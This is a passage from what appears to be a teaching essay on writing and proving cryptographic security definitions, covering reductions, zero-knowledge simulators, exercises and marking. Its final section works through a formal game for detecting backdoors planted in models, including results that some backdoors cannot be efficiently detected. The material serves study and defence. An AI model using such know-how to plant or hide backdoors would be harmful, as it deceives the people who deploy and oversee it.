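| 0 | a, b, c (the left list) |
| 1 | x, b, c |
| 2 | x, y, c |
| 3 | x, y, z (the right list) |

Nobody ever runs steps 1 and 2, which exist only for the argument. If pᵢ is the probability that the adversary outputs 1 at step i, its advantage is

p₃ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂)

Each bracket measures how well the adversary detects a change in a single message, which a second adversary can use in the one-message game. For the middle bracket, this second adversary submits b and y as its two messages, encrypts x and c itself with its own seeds, and passes all three ciphertexts to the first. If no adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰ in the one-message game, no bracket can exceed 2⁻⁶⁰. Over 2²⁰ messages, the total is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

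Students should always check that the one-message adversary can produce the other ciphertexts. If Alice uses the same one-time pad for two messages, it can't, because it doesn't know the pad. Reusing the pad reveals the sum of the two messages, which is enough for an advantage of 1. A student who skipped the check would double the one-message advantage of 0 and wrongly conclude that the two-message advantage is also 0.

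Whoever writes a definition can save other people this work by letting the adversary submit many pairs of messages from the start, as Rosulek's libraries do. Lindell uses a definition of this kind in one of his proofs and finds it much easier to work with, partly because the hybrid argument is already built in.

### What a reduction tells the author of a definition

A definition can look reasonable and still be impossible to meet. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives zero-knowledge proofs as an example. When cryptographers first defined them, they wondered whether any hard problem had such a proof, and Goldreich says students still react the same way. It seems intuitively impossible to prove a hard statement without revealing anything else.

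A reduction showed that such proofs exist if one-way functions do. Most people find it plausible that some processes are hard to reverse. Goldreich prefers simple assumptions like this because people can judge them more reliably than they can judge a claim that a complicated system meets a complicated definition.

Without a proof, an author may also miss a conflict between two definitions that each look fine. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes researchers who wanted both a secret ballot and a result anyone can check. Some definitions were so strong that no voting system could have both properties. A class that writes two requirements for one system should look for a system that meets both before refining either.

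A reduction with explicit numbers also shows how far a guarantee stretches. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, describes a result on CBC-MAC, a standard way to turn a block cipher into a tag that shows who sent a message. If the adversary sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, its chance of forging a tag exceeds its chance of breaking the cipher by at most

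2m²q² / 2ⁿ

where n is the block length in bits. For the cipher AES (n = 128) and a billion messages of one kilobyte (m = 64), this is about 2⁻⁵⁵. A thousand times as many messages would make it a million times larger. The theorem also requires all the messages to have the same length, and CBC-MAC really does fail if the lengths vary.

### Simulation with three colours

Keeler and Smyth retell a well-known zero-knowledge proof that needs no mathematics. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds the balls behind their back, switches them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were switched. If the balls had the same colour, you would be right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. But the friend already knew each answer and could have acted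 as a simulator, writing down the whole conversation without you.

The usual classroom example is a graph, a set of dots joined by lines called edges. The prover claims to know a way to give each dot one of three colours so that every edge joins two different colours. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard for a large graph. The prover wants to convince a verifier that one exists without revealing it, and they repeat these steps:

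1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red dots might become blue, and seals each dot's new colour in an envelope.
2. The verifier names an edge.
3. The prover opens the two envelopes at its ends.
4. The verifier checks that the two colours differ.

Suppose the graph has 100 edges and no valid colouring. Whatever the prover seals in the envelopes, at least one edge is wrong, and a verifier who picks an edge at random finds it with probability at least 0.01. A cheating prover therefore survives one round with probability at most 0.99, and 1,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004. (One sentence in Lindell's tutorial gives the chance of cheating in a round as 1 divided by the number of edges, which would be 0.01, but the formula after it uses the right figure.)

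It is tempting to stop there and argue that the verifier only ever sees two random colours. Lindell insists on a simulator. A dishonest verifier might choose edges in some clever way after examining the envelopes, and the proof has to cover every such strategy. The simulator doesn't know a colouring. In each round it does the following:

1. It guesses which edge the verifier will name.
2. It puts two different random colours in the envelopes for that edge and junk in all the others.
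3. It shows the envelopes to the verifier, which names an edge.
4. If the guess was right, it opens the two envelopes and keeps the round. If not, it returns the verifier to its state at the start of the round and tries again.

The envelopes hide the guess, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/100 and a round takes about 100 attempts on average. A thousand rounds take about 100,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer. Cryptographers call returning to an earlier state "rewinding". Lindell compares it to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, which then runs with no trace of what happened after the snapshot.

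The finished record contains sealed envelopes, the verifier's choices, and two different random colours each time, all with the same probabilities as in a real conversation. The verifier could have produced such a record without meeting the prover, by running the simulator on a copy of itself. It could therefore have worked out from its own imitation anything it can work out from the real conversation. It does learn that the graph has a colouring, but the definition allows this, because it only requires that the verifier learn nothing more when the claim is true.

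Students may ask why a cheating prover can't do what the simulator does. The simulator can rewind the verifier, which a real prover can't do because it gets only one answer from the verifier in each round.

#### From envelopes to real cryptography

The envelopes stand for commitments, which fix a value now and hide it until later. The kind Lindell uses hides the value only from efficient algorithms. A verifier that could break these commitments would see the junk and could always choose an edge other than the one the simulator guessed, so the simulator would never finish.

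To rule this out, Lindell imagines a second simulator that knows a colouring and fills every envelope honestly, but still guesses edges and rewinds. Only the rewinding distinguishes it from the real prover, and the record does not show rewinding. The first simulator differs from it only in what the unopened envelopes contain, and Lindell shows by reduction that any efficient algorithm that could detect this difference could be used to break the commitments. Each step of the argument changes one thing, just as the hybrid argument changes one message at a time.

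#### When the simulator fails

Suppose the prover saves time by sending the envelopes for all 1,000 rounds at once. The simulator then has to guess all 1,000 edges correctly in one attempt, which has probability 100⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Rewinding doesn't help, because the verifier can choose new edges whenever the envelopes change. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved that no simulator that only queries the verifier as an oracle can succeed here.

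Lindell describes two solutions. The verifier can seal its choice of edges before it sees any envelopes, which changes the protocol. Or the definition can cover only verifiers that follow the instructions, which weakens the adversary. Under that definition, the simulator picks the edges at random itself and never rewinds.

The coloured balls example shows that assuming a weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. The simple simulator covers only a friend who follows the rules. A friend who shuffles the balls without keeping track doesn't know the answer in advance, and learns from you where each ball went.

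### Games and simulators compared

Encryption has both a game-based definition, the two-message game, and a simulation-based one, semantic security. Semantic security requires a simulator that can guess facts about a message without its ciphertext nearly as well as the adversary can with it. Lindell's simulator draws its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message, gives the result to the adversary, and repeats whatever the adversary outputs. If the adversary did noticeably better with the real ciphertext, its success could be used to tell an encryption of the message from an encryption of zeros, and so to win the two-message game. A scheme that is secure in the game is therefore semantically secure.

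A game specifies the adversary's moves and one kind of failure, but it can mislead if its author overlooks another kind. Lindell mentions sealed-bid auctions, where nobody should be able to bid exactly $1 more than a rival. A beginner might require only that the bids stay secret, but secrecy alone doesn't prevent this. Keeler and Smyth describe a public-key scheme for votes in which anyone can multiply part of a ciphertext by a public number to raise the hidden value by one. A bidder could use it to outbid a rival by $1 without learning either bid.

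A simulation-based definition describes an ideal world instead. In the auction's ideal world, everyone hands their bid to a trusted third party, who announces the result. The real protocol is secure if, for every adversary attacking it, some simulator in the ideal world achieves the same effect. Nobody in the ideal world can base a bid on one they haven't seen, so the definition excludes the $1 trick even if whoever wrote it never thought of that trick. *MPC Study Group*, a set of notes on Lindell's tutorial, describes the ideal world as a list of the attacks the definition allows, with every other attack forbidden.

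The reader has to check carefully what the ideal world lets the adversary do. Lindell's ideal world for two parties lets the adversary receive its own result and then stop the other party from receiving theirs, because no protocol can prevent this in general. Somebody who reads only that a protocol is "as good as a trusted third party" may expect a guarantee of fairness that the definition doesn't include.

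Giving the simulator too much power can also make a definition worthless. With unlimited time, a simulator could find the colouring by brute force, so a prover that published its colouring would count as revealing nothing. Lindell shows that the order of quantifiers can cause the same fault. If the negligible bound may differ for each graph, it can be useless until the security parameter is exponentially larger than the graph. A brute-force search then counts as polynomial time, so every such proof is trivially zero-knowledge.

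Simulation also requires a description of the ideal behaviour. This is easy to give for a trusted auctioneer, but if people can't agree on what an ideally honest AI would do, they have nothing to compare a real one with. In that case, a game about one specific failure is a better start.

### Can a proof prove too little?

Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they added that even elegant definitions miss many kinds of attack.

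*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a case involving Lindell himself. To set up a shared key, two Bluetooth devices each send the other a point on a curve, given by two numbers x and y. Each device then displays a six-digit check number, and the owner presses a button if the two match. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation.

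The real devices computed the check number from the points' x values and ignored the y values. An attacker between the devices could replace each y with 0, and the displays would still match. A quarter of the time, both devices then computed the key 0, which the attacker knew. In his proof, Lindell treated each point as a single object and used the whole point in the check, so in his version the displays would almost certainly have differed. He had proved something about a slightly different protocol, and proof-checking software would not have detected the difference.

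Goldreich had replied to the first paper in 2006, soon after it appeared online. He argued that modern cryptography owes its progress to what people prove, not to the use of proofs as such. People had also proved schemes "secure" under poor definitions, such as the one that requires only that the key stay secret, and attackers later broke those schemes. He was amazed that anyone blamed the proofs for this. He accepted that a rigorous analysis can contain mistakes, but took this as a reason to be more careful.

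Goldreich also disagrees with Koblitz and Menezes about contrived counterexamples, which the method in these lessons depends on. By his account, they take a contrived counterexample as a sign that nobody could find a realistic one. He replies that a contrived example often shows a conceptual fault more clearly, because realistic ones contain distracting details. He adds that some attacks that once seemed contrived, such as those in which the adversary can have any ciphertext decrypted, later harmed real systems.

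Goldreich has the better argument about counterexamples, at least for teaching, as the ladder of failed definitions showed. But it is hard to dismiss the Bluetooth case as only a reason to be more careful, because Lindell is an expert and the gap was in the description of the system, which his proof took for granted. Koblitz and Menezes also warn that a claimed proof may discourage people from looking for attacks. They prefer the word "argument" because any educated person feels free to question an argument, and teachers could use that word too.

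Rogaway's experience shows that a definition can support correct proofs and still serve its users badly. In 1997 he and three colleagues defined shared-key encryption as a randomised algorithm that provides secrecy. Users often assumed that the encryption also detected tampering, and they often failed to supply good random bits. They also needed to protect message headers that they couldn't encrypt.

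Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and his colleagues changed the syntax. The algorithm now takes the header and a nonce, a value such as a counter that never repeats under the same key, and needs no randomness. Their game does not let the adversary request two encryptions with the same nonce, which blocks the matching attack. So the rule that secure encryption must be random, which students derive from that attack, holds only for the older syntax. Rogaway could not have used a reduction to find out which syntax users needed. He concludes that cryptographers construct their definitions to suit a purpose, and contrasts this with Goldreich's view of the field as a science that discovers what is true.

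### How much to teach

The case for teaching proofs is that people who have never tried one tend to write unusable definitions. This is plausible given how reductions work, but nobody has tested it on students. D could attack the generator only because it could play the challenger and check whether A had won. If the rule were "the adversary wins if it learns something the sender would mind losing", D couldn't check it, and the proof would stop at step 4. Goldreich mentions Moni Naor's related idea of classifying assumptions by how hard it is to verify a counterexample to them. Doing one reduction by hand should teach a student to ask whether anyone can compute the winning rule.

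The argument for stopping early is that the material gets harder quickly. Bitansky considers the ability to read and write proofs perhaps the most important prerequisite for his course, and Lindell says newcomers often find simulation hard. In Lindell's next example after the basic colouring proof, the obvious simulator can take exponential time on average because of a negligible difference between two probabilities. Somebody defining a property for the first time hardly needs to worry about that problem, though it matters a great deal to cryptographers. Some alignment researchers also think they can do their own work without full proofs.

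Bitansky warns his students that AI can probably solve all their homework. A teacher who sets routine reductions should therefore expect some students to hand in proofs they don't understand. It would be better to ask them to explain on the board what information D has at each step.

A sensible compromise is to teach everyone one reduction, the hybrid argument, and the simulator with ideal envelopes. This would take about two 90-minute sessions, though that is a guess. Students who go on to write simulation-based definitions can then learn the material in the middle column.

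| Technique | Everyone | Authors of simulation-based definitions | Future cryptographers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | The pad proof, by hand | The step from envelopes to commitments | Proofs with the best possible bounds |
| Hybrid argument | Multiplying the bound by the number of messages, and checking when that is valid | Lindell's second simulator | Long sequences of games |
| Simulation | The three-colour simulator, and why a cheating prover can't copy it | Ideal worlds, in sections 6.1 and 6.2 of Lindell | Section 5.4 of Lindell, and sections 7 to 10 |

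## Exercises in writing definitions and how to mark them

A student can follow every lesson so far and still be unable to write a definition alone, because the teacher chose the definitions and knew where they would fail. In the version Oregon State University publishes, Rosulek's second chapter aims to teach students to write, understand and interpret security definitions, and to show that a scheme is insecure by attacking it. Problem sets tend to have students practise attacks, so a teacher has to adapt research papers into exercises for some of the other skills.

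### Breaking a scheme

In the simplest exercise, students are given a scheme and a definition and decide whether the scheme meets the definition. *Homework 3* (Goel, 2026) uses this exercise for security under chosen-plaintext attack. Students must describe a concrete attack if they think a scheme is insecure, but need only explain informally why if they think it is secure. This suits newcomers to alignment, who need practice in finding attacks more than in writing proofs.

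A problem set from NYU makes students work out who knows what. It uses a pseudorandom function f, which takes a key and an input, and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A standard way to encrypt a message m under a secret key k is to pick a random r and send r together with f(k, r) + m, adding bit by bit. The problem swaps k and r inside f, so the ciphertext is r together with f(r, k) + m, and students must decide whether this scheme is secure.

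The scheme is insecure for some choices of f, because r now acts as the function's key and everybody can see it. If f is a block cipher such as AES, the adversary asks for an encryption of all zeros and receives r and f(r, k). It then runs the cipher backwards with r as the key to recover k. It can now decrypt everything, so its advantage is 1. The problem set gives one point for describing decryption and proving correctness, and six for the question about security. Students can trade half a point for a small hint or two points for a bigger one.

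The problems in LibreTexts' *Exercises* come from Rosulek's chapter on chosen-plaintext attacks. In one, students give the decryption algorithm for each of several schemes, then either prove the scheme secure or give an adversary and its advantage. Rosulek offers no solutions to the book's exercises, so a teacher has to work them out before marking.

A harder problem in the set concerns ciphertexts that are only slightly longer than the message. With ten extra bits, there are 1,024 times as many ciphertexts as messages, so the average message has at most 1,024 possible ciphertexts. An adversary that encrypts a randomly chosen message twice gets the same ciphertext both times with probability at least 1/1,024, which gives the matching attack an advantage of about 0.001 or more. No scheme can therefore satisfy a student's definition that requires both ciphertexts this short and a much smaller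 advantage.

Barak's warm-up for students who are out of practice with probability uses the German Enigma machine, which never encrypted a letter as itself. In 1941 Mavis Batey, a British codebreaker, noticed that a long message contained no L, and realised that the operator had pressed L over and over. Barak asks how likely it is that 50 random letters contain no L. The answer is (25/26)⁵⁰, or about 0.14, so a missing L would be weak evidence in a message that short. For 500 letters, the probability is about three in a billion.

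### Building a separating example

To build a separating example, a student has to understand two definitions well enough to find something that meets one but not the other. In one of the LibreTexts problems, a scheme puts 00 in front of every ciphertext, and decryption discards those two bits. As with the one-time pad that adds a 0, the ciphertexts still hide the message but no longer look random.

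A small change to this scheme separates two definitions that matter more in practice. Suppose we take any scheme that is secure under chosen-plaintext attack, add a 0 to the end of every ciphertext, and have decryption ignore the last bit. The new scheme is exactly as secure under this kind of attack, because an adversary against the old scheme can add the 0 to each ciphertext itself and then run any attack that works on the new one.

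Now let the adversary request decryptions as well. The game has to refuse to decrypt the challenger's own ciphertext, or every adversary would win trivially. The attack takes three steps:

1. The adversary submits m₀ and m₁ and receives a ciphertext c followed by 0.
2. It asks for the decryption of c followed by 1. The oracle answers, because this is a different string.
3. Decryption ignores the last bit and returns the message, so the adversary knows which one the challenger encrypted.

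The adversary's advantage is 1. It made this ciphertext itself, and Oregon State University's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* explains that the chosen-plaintext definition covers only what honestly made ciphertexts reveal.

An ignored bit can cause harm, though students may object that it can't. For example, if a bank blocks repeated payments by rejecting any ciphertext it has already seen, an attacker can flip the last bit and send the same payment twice.

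In *Chosen Ciphertext Security*, Barak (2005) asks students for a separating example that also breaks a protocol. To log in, a client encrypts a PIN with the server's public key, and the server replies "START" if the PIN is right. Students must find an encryption scheme that is secure under chosen-plaintext attack but lets an attacker who intercepts the messages recover the PIN.

One answer is to encrypt each bit of the PIN separately. The attacker replaces the first encrypted bit with an encryption of 0, which anyone can make with the public key. If the server still replies "START", the first bit was 0. Otherwise, it was 1. A four-digit PIN fits in 14 bits, so the attacker needs only 14 logins.

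### Removing a trivial win

Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, describes a trivial win that is easy to find and hard to remove. Onion routing hides who is talking to whom by sending a message through a chain of computers. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption, and each computer removes one. With three computers, a student's first game might have these worlds:

- In world 1, the adversary can request an encryption of any message and give any ciphertext to any computer, which removes a layer and returns the result.
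- In world 0, encryption requests and the first two computers return random bits, and the third computer always reports an error.

An adversary can request an encryption of "hello", pass it through the three computers in order, and output 1 if "hello" comes out. This adversary has an advantage of 1 against every scheme, because correctness requires the message to come out.

The student can forbid this behaviour, or allow it and give the adversary no credit at the end. Rogaway and Yusi Zhang also suggest having the oracle return a blank in both worlds whenever correctness alone determines the real answer. When Rogaway tried to write out the forbidden cases by hand, the code became so complicated that it was hard to check.

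Their rule also shows why flipping the ignored bit is a legitimate win, though a student may think it trivial. Correctness determines how c followed by 0 must decrypt, so the oracle should refuse that request. It doesn't determine what happens to c followed by 1, which another correct scheme could reject as damaged. The oracle should therefore answer that request, which lets the adversary win.

Experts also write definitions that restrict the adversary too much. In 1995 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published a definition of security for protocols that give two computers a shared key for one session. The adversary had to tell a session's key from a random string, and the game ended once it asked for this test. Charles Rackoff found a protocol that met the definition but was not secure enough for some applications that would use the key. A revised definition solved the problem by letting the adversary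 continue after the test.

### Criticising a draft

Students can practise criticism on a definition that experts got wrong. Rogaway discusses a 2012 definition of online authenticated encryption, which encrypts a long message as it arrives instead of storing it all first. The definition was supposed to give security even when users repeat a nonce. By 2014, a dozen schemes in one competition claimed to meet it. Rogaway has five complaints:

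- It allows an attack that users would not expect.
- The scheme fixes the size of the blocks, although only the user knows how much memory or delay is acceptable.
- Encryption has to work online, but decryption doesn't.
- It covers only messages whose length is a multiple of the block size.
- It compares schemes with an ideal that a real scheme could improve on.

A class can work through the unexpected attack. Suppose the attacker can put text in front of a 16-byte secret and see the result encrypted, always with the same nonce. Each ciphertext block is 16 bytes long and depends only on the message up to the end of that block. The attacker adds 15 known bytes, so the first block contains those and the first byte of the secret. It then tries the 256 possible values for that byte until the first ciphertext block matches the original one. Repeating this with one fewer known byte each time reveals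 the whole secret in at most 16 × 257 = 4,112 requests, while guessing the whole secret at once could take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Rogaway concedes that every online scheme may be vulnerable to attacks like this, in which case people expected too much. Students should likewise say whether a better definition could avoid the fault they found.

This example is too technical for a first attempt. Beginners could start with the game in the MIT lecture notes that leaves out the encryption oracle, then exchange drafts of their own definitions. Each reader should respond with a specific bad system that satisfies the draft or a good one that fails it.

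### Writing a definition from a description

Albrecht ends his lecture with one exercise, to define a pseudorandom function. His students have just seen the definition for block ciphers, and the answer is almost the same. In the ideal world for block ciphers, the challenger answers each new request with a random block that it hasn't used before. For a pseudorandom function, it may give two different requests the same answer.

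A student who copies the earlier game without replacing its random permutation with a random function gets a definition that excludes good functions. With 8-bit outputs, a perfectly random function repeats an answer within twenty distinct queries with probability about 0.53. A permutation never does, so an adversary that looks for repeats has an advantage of 0.53 against the random function. With 128-bit outputs, no practical adversary would gain a noticeable advantage this way.

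The publisher's page for the textbook by Guo and colleagues doesn't show any of its exercises, so a teacher should look at the exercises before choosing the book for them.

A description in ordinary words is harder, because students have to notice what needs defining. A good one is: "Bidders in an auction send in sealed bids, and the auctioneer opens them all on Friday. Define a secure way to seal a bid." A student might write:

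> Seal is an algorithm that turns a bid into an envelope. An adversary names two bids of equal length, and the challenger seals one of them. Seal is secure if every adversary that runs for at most 2⁶⁰ steps has an advantage below 2⁻⁴⁰ in telling which bid was sealed.

An empty envelope meets this definition because it looks the same whatever the bid is, so every adversary has an advantage of 0. The draft protects the bid's secrecy but doesn't stop the bidder from cheating. On Friday the bidder can wait until the others have opened their bids of $90 and $100, then claim that the empty envelope meant $101.

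It also has no algorithm for opening an envelope, so the student can't say what it would mean to change a bid. Rogaway advises authors to pay more attention to syntax for this reason, because it limits which security properties they can express. A better version has three algorithms:

- Setup draws a public random value p.
- Seal takes p and a bid, and returns an envelope and an opening, which the bidder keeps secret until Friday.
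- Check takes p, an envelope, a bid and an opening, and accepts or rejects.

Correctness requires Check to accept whatever Seal produces. The revised definition keeps the draft's game and adds a second one for the dishonest bidder. In the second game, the adversary receives p and wins if it produces one envelope with openings for two different bids, both of which Check accepts. Its probability of winning must be below 2⁻⁴⁰. This is the definition of a commitment, and cryptographers call the first game's requirement hiding and the second's binding.

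#### Finding the remaining faults

Students will probably leave out Setup. Without it, if any envelope has openings for two different bids, some short program prints the envelope and both openings and wins every time. The program counts even if nobody knows how to write it, because the definition covers every adversary.

Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, describes this problem for hash functions, which shorten a string of any length to, for example, 160 bits. There are twice as many 161-bit strings as possible outputs, so two of them must share an output, and a short program can print that pair. Theorists usually solve this by adding a public key that the user chooses at random. Rogaway objects that real hash functions have no such key. He would leave the function without a key and have each theorem give an explicit way to turn an attack on a larger system into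 a pair of strings that share an output.

Students may also require both hiding and binding against adversaries with unlimited time, which is impossible. If an envelope hides the bid perfectly, it could equally well contain $100 or $200. So an opening must exist for each, and an adversary with unlimited time can find both, which breaks binding.

A scheme by Moni Naor shows that the definition with limits can be met. It seals one bit at a time, using a random 300-bit string p and a generator G that stretches 100 bits to 300. The bidder picks a seed s and sends G(s) to seal a 0, or G(s) + p to seal a 1. The opening is s. Both envelopes look random to anybody who can't break G. To open one envelope as both a 0 and a 1, the bidder needs two seeds whose outputs add up to p. There are 2²⁰⁰ pairs of seeds and 2³⁰⁰ possible values of p, so such a pair exists with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

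A strong student may notice that a bidder can still copy a rival's envelope, wait for the rival to open it, and copy the opening too. It is unclear from the description whether this matters, so the student should ask.

### A marking scheme

Rogaway's three essays don't include a marking scheme, but their advice is specific enough to build one from. The weights below are untested guesses, and the last column gives the marks for the student's draft.

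| Criterion | What earns full marks | Marks | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Every algorithm with its inputs and outputs, separate from security | 3 | 1 |
| Correctness | What must happen when nobody attacks | 2 | 0 |
| Adversary | Everyone who might attack, and what they can see and choose | 3 | 1 |
| Winning rule | The whole worry, so that no obviously bad system passes | 5 | 2 |
| Trivial wins | A rule that blocks them and forbids nothing else | 2 | 2 |
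| Achievability | A system that meets the definition, or a reason to expect one | 2 | 0 |
| Explanation | Clear names, and reasons for each choice, kept apart from the definition | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 6 |

The draft earns full marks for trivial wins because it requires bids of equal length. It loses marks in four rows for one oversight, because the writer forgot that a bidder might cheat. That is harsh for a first attempt, and Rogaway says that first attempts at complex definitions, including his own, usually contain poor choices or outright errors. It would be fairer to return the first draft with the empty envelope as the only comment, and to mark the second. The revised definition, with Naor's scheme showing that it is achievable, would get 17 marks even without an explanation.

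The explanation should get its own marks because readers can't use a definition they don't understand. According to Rogaway, people skip a badly written proof or convince themselves that they could redo it, but nothing that follows a badly written definition makes sense. Albrecht tells his students to name the definition a scheme meets and say what that means, instead of writing that the scheme "is secure".

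Rogaway also warns against writing a definition with an expected solution in mind. A student who defines a sealed bid as "a bid encrypted with the auctioneer's public key" has described one scheme, in which the auctioneer can read the bids before Friday. The student should lose marks on both the syntax and the winning rule.

His main test of a definition is how many people go on to use it and whether they find out anything interesting. That can take years, so the test doesn't suit homework.

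### What proof-checking software can do

HOPSCOTCH (Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for checking security proofs in Lean 4, a general-purpose proof checker. The user writes the two worlds of a game, fills in a chain of intermediate games, and justifies each step. Lean checks the steps, and a general theorem turns the chain into a bound on the adversary's advantage.

EasyCrypt is an older, specialised tool for proofs about games. ProofFrog also presents a proof as a chain of games, written in a language similar to C and Java, and automatically checks whether neighbouring games are equivalent. Dziembowski and colleagues describe it as lighter and more automatic than their own tool, so it is probably the easier one to try in a short course, but users can't fall back on the rest of Lean when the automation fails.

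Their introductory example shows how a checker can help a student. It proves that a scheme is secure in the two-message game if its ciphertexts look random. The proof replaces encryptions of the left message with random strings, then replaces those strings with encryptions of the right message. If no adversary has an advantage above ε in telling ciphertexts from random strings, none has an advantage above 2ε in the two-message game. The middle of the proof works only because the two messages have the same length. A student who forgot to require this would get stuck there and could work out what was missing.

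No checker can determine whether a definition matches what its author meant. If a student gave HOPSCOTCH the sealed-bid draft and a correct proof that an empty envelope meets it, Lean would accept the proof. Like most similar tools, HOPSCOTCH also doesn't check that a reduction runs in a reasonable time, so the user has to check the running time.

A checked proof doesn't show that the student understood it, because an AI tool may have written it. Dziembowski and colleagues used AI tools while writing their Lean code, and one tool constructed a complete proof from the statement of a result.

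### Rules on AI help

Ozdemir's *Course Information* for a Georgia Tech course forbids students to use AI to solve homework problems or to write, check or edit their solutions. They may not enter a homework problem into an AI for any reason. They may use AI to learn about the course's topics, and Ozdemir calls it a great tool for this. The reason for the ban is that students are supposed to learn by thinking about the problems, and they learn less if they use AI instead.

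This is one course, so it doesn't show what cryptography teachers generally allow. Homework counts for 60 percent of its grade, and weekly problem sets counted for 40 percent in Barak's 2016 course. Teachers who grade like this have a strong reason to care who did the work.

For definitions, the ban on checking matters most. A student could ask an AI for bad systems that meet a draft, but finding those systems is the skill the exercise is meant to train. A teacher could reasonably allow this after students have handed in their own attacks, because more counterexamples would then help them revise, but Ozdemir's rules would still forbid it. The rules encourage students to solve problems together, as long as they write their own solutions and name their collaborators, so students could still attack one another's drafts.

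### What students find hard

Barak tells his students that cryptography is difficult because they have to think like an attacker, which is very different from designing an algorithm and arguing that it works well. He says they also have to deal with every possible attack, often in proofs by contradiction with several twists of logic. He adds that defining security is hard in itself and takes a lot of creativity.

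This account comes from an experienced teacher and gives no figures, and the problem sets above don't come with results. A teacher who wants to know how often students make a particular mistake would need to look for studies in computing education or collect some data. For example, the teacher could set the sealed-bid exercise before the course and a similar problem afterwards. A colleague who doesn't know which drafts came first could then count how many in each set an obviously bad system would satisfy.

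## Reading published definitions from AI safety with students

Students who have criticised each other's drafts can move on to published definitions. Three from AI safety make good class readings, because a student can find a limit or fault in each with pencil and paper. The class can examine each definition in the same order: syntax, correctness, adversary, winning rule and bound, then what the definition leaves out. This routine is an untested suggestion. The results below are mostly theorems, which hold only under their stated assumptions.

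### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, but normally on almost all other inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to be able to defend against a backdoor.

The syntax has two parts. One is a class of functions, each of which takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. The other is a detector, an algorithm that receives a function and an input and either accepts or rejects. The game goes as follows:

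1. The defender fixes a detector, and the attacker learns how it works.
2. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a clean function f from the class.
3. The challenger draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
4. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and the probability that it differs on a random input must be at most ε.
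5. The challenger tosses a fair coin and gives the detector either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
6. The detector wins if it accepts f or rejects f*.

The detector can read the function's full description and request random inputs labelled with the function's outputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

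Here the defender tries to tell two worlds apart, and the adversary tries to make them look alike. If a detector wins with probability 1 − δ, its probability of rejecting is 1 − 2δ higher in the backdoored world than in the clean one. The definition has no separate correctness clause, but the winning rule covers correctness. A detector that rejects everything catches every backdoor but wins only half the time, because it is wrong in every clean case.

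#### Why the trigger is random

Students may object to step 3, since a real attacker would choose the trigger. A small class of functions from the paper shows what would go wrong if the definition allowed this. Each function returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would give f a random special input a, name a as the trigger, and give f* a different random special input. Whether the detector received f or f*, it would see a function with a random special input, and an input that gives almost no information about that function, so it could hardly do better than guess. The same attack works if the attacker only sees the trigger before choosing f, which is the version Christiano and colleagues give.

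In the published order, the attacker must commit to a before the trigger exists. The trigger almost never equals a, so f returns 0 on the trigger and f* has to return 1. The only function in the class that returns 1 on the trigger is the one whose special input is the trigger. A detector that rejects whenever the function returns 1 on the input the detector receives wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

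The definition restricts the attacker because defence would otherwise be impossible, much as cryptographers limit an adversary's running time. It also makes the defender's task easier, since the defender only has to judge one input at a time. Goldwasser and three colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect by examining the model alone.

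#### What the authors prove

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a detector can achieve depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The lowest chance of failure the detector can achieve is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, but never more than one half, because it can always guess.

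Students can work through a small game by hand in which the defender loses. The function class contains all 1,024 ways of labelling ten equally likely inputs with 0s and 1s, so its VC dimension is 10. The attacker picks f at random from this class and, after seeing the trigger, flips f's answer on it. The two functions differ on one input in ten, which the rules allow if ε is 0.1. A random function with one answer flipped is still a random function, so the defender cannot tell which of the two it was given.

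If the VC dimension is still 10 and ε is one in a million, the detector draws about 200,000 labelled examples and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that these examples include one where f and f* differ is at most one in five. The detector repeats this with fresh examples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. According to the proof sketch, it fails with probability at most about 0.00015.

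That detector takes exponential time, but the paper shows that an efficient one exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. Some classes are also efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, although the paper's example is contrived and relies on functions that look up values in a shared random table.

If the class contains every circuit of polynomial size, no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The proof is a hybrid argument that a class can follow in outline:

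| Program | Answer on the trigger | Why the next step goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| f, a scrambled pseudorandom function | Computed from the key | The next program behaves identically, so scrambling hides the change |
| A middle program, with an altered key | The same answer, stored in the code | The altered key reveals nothing about this answer, so its opposite looks just as random |
| f* | The opposite answer, stored in the code | |

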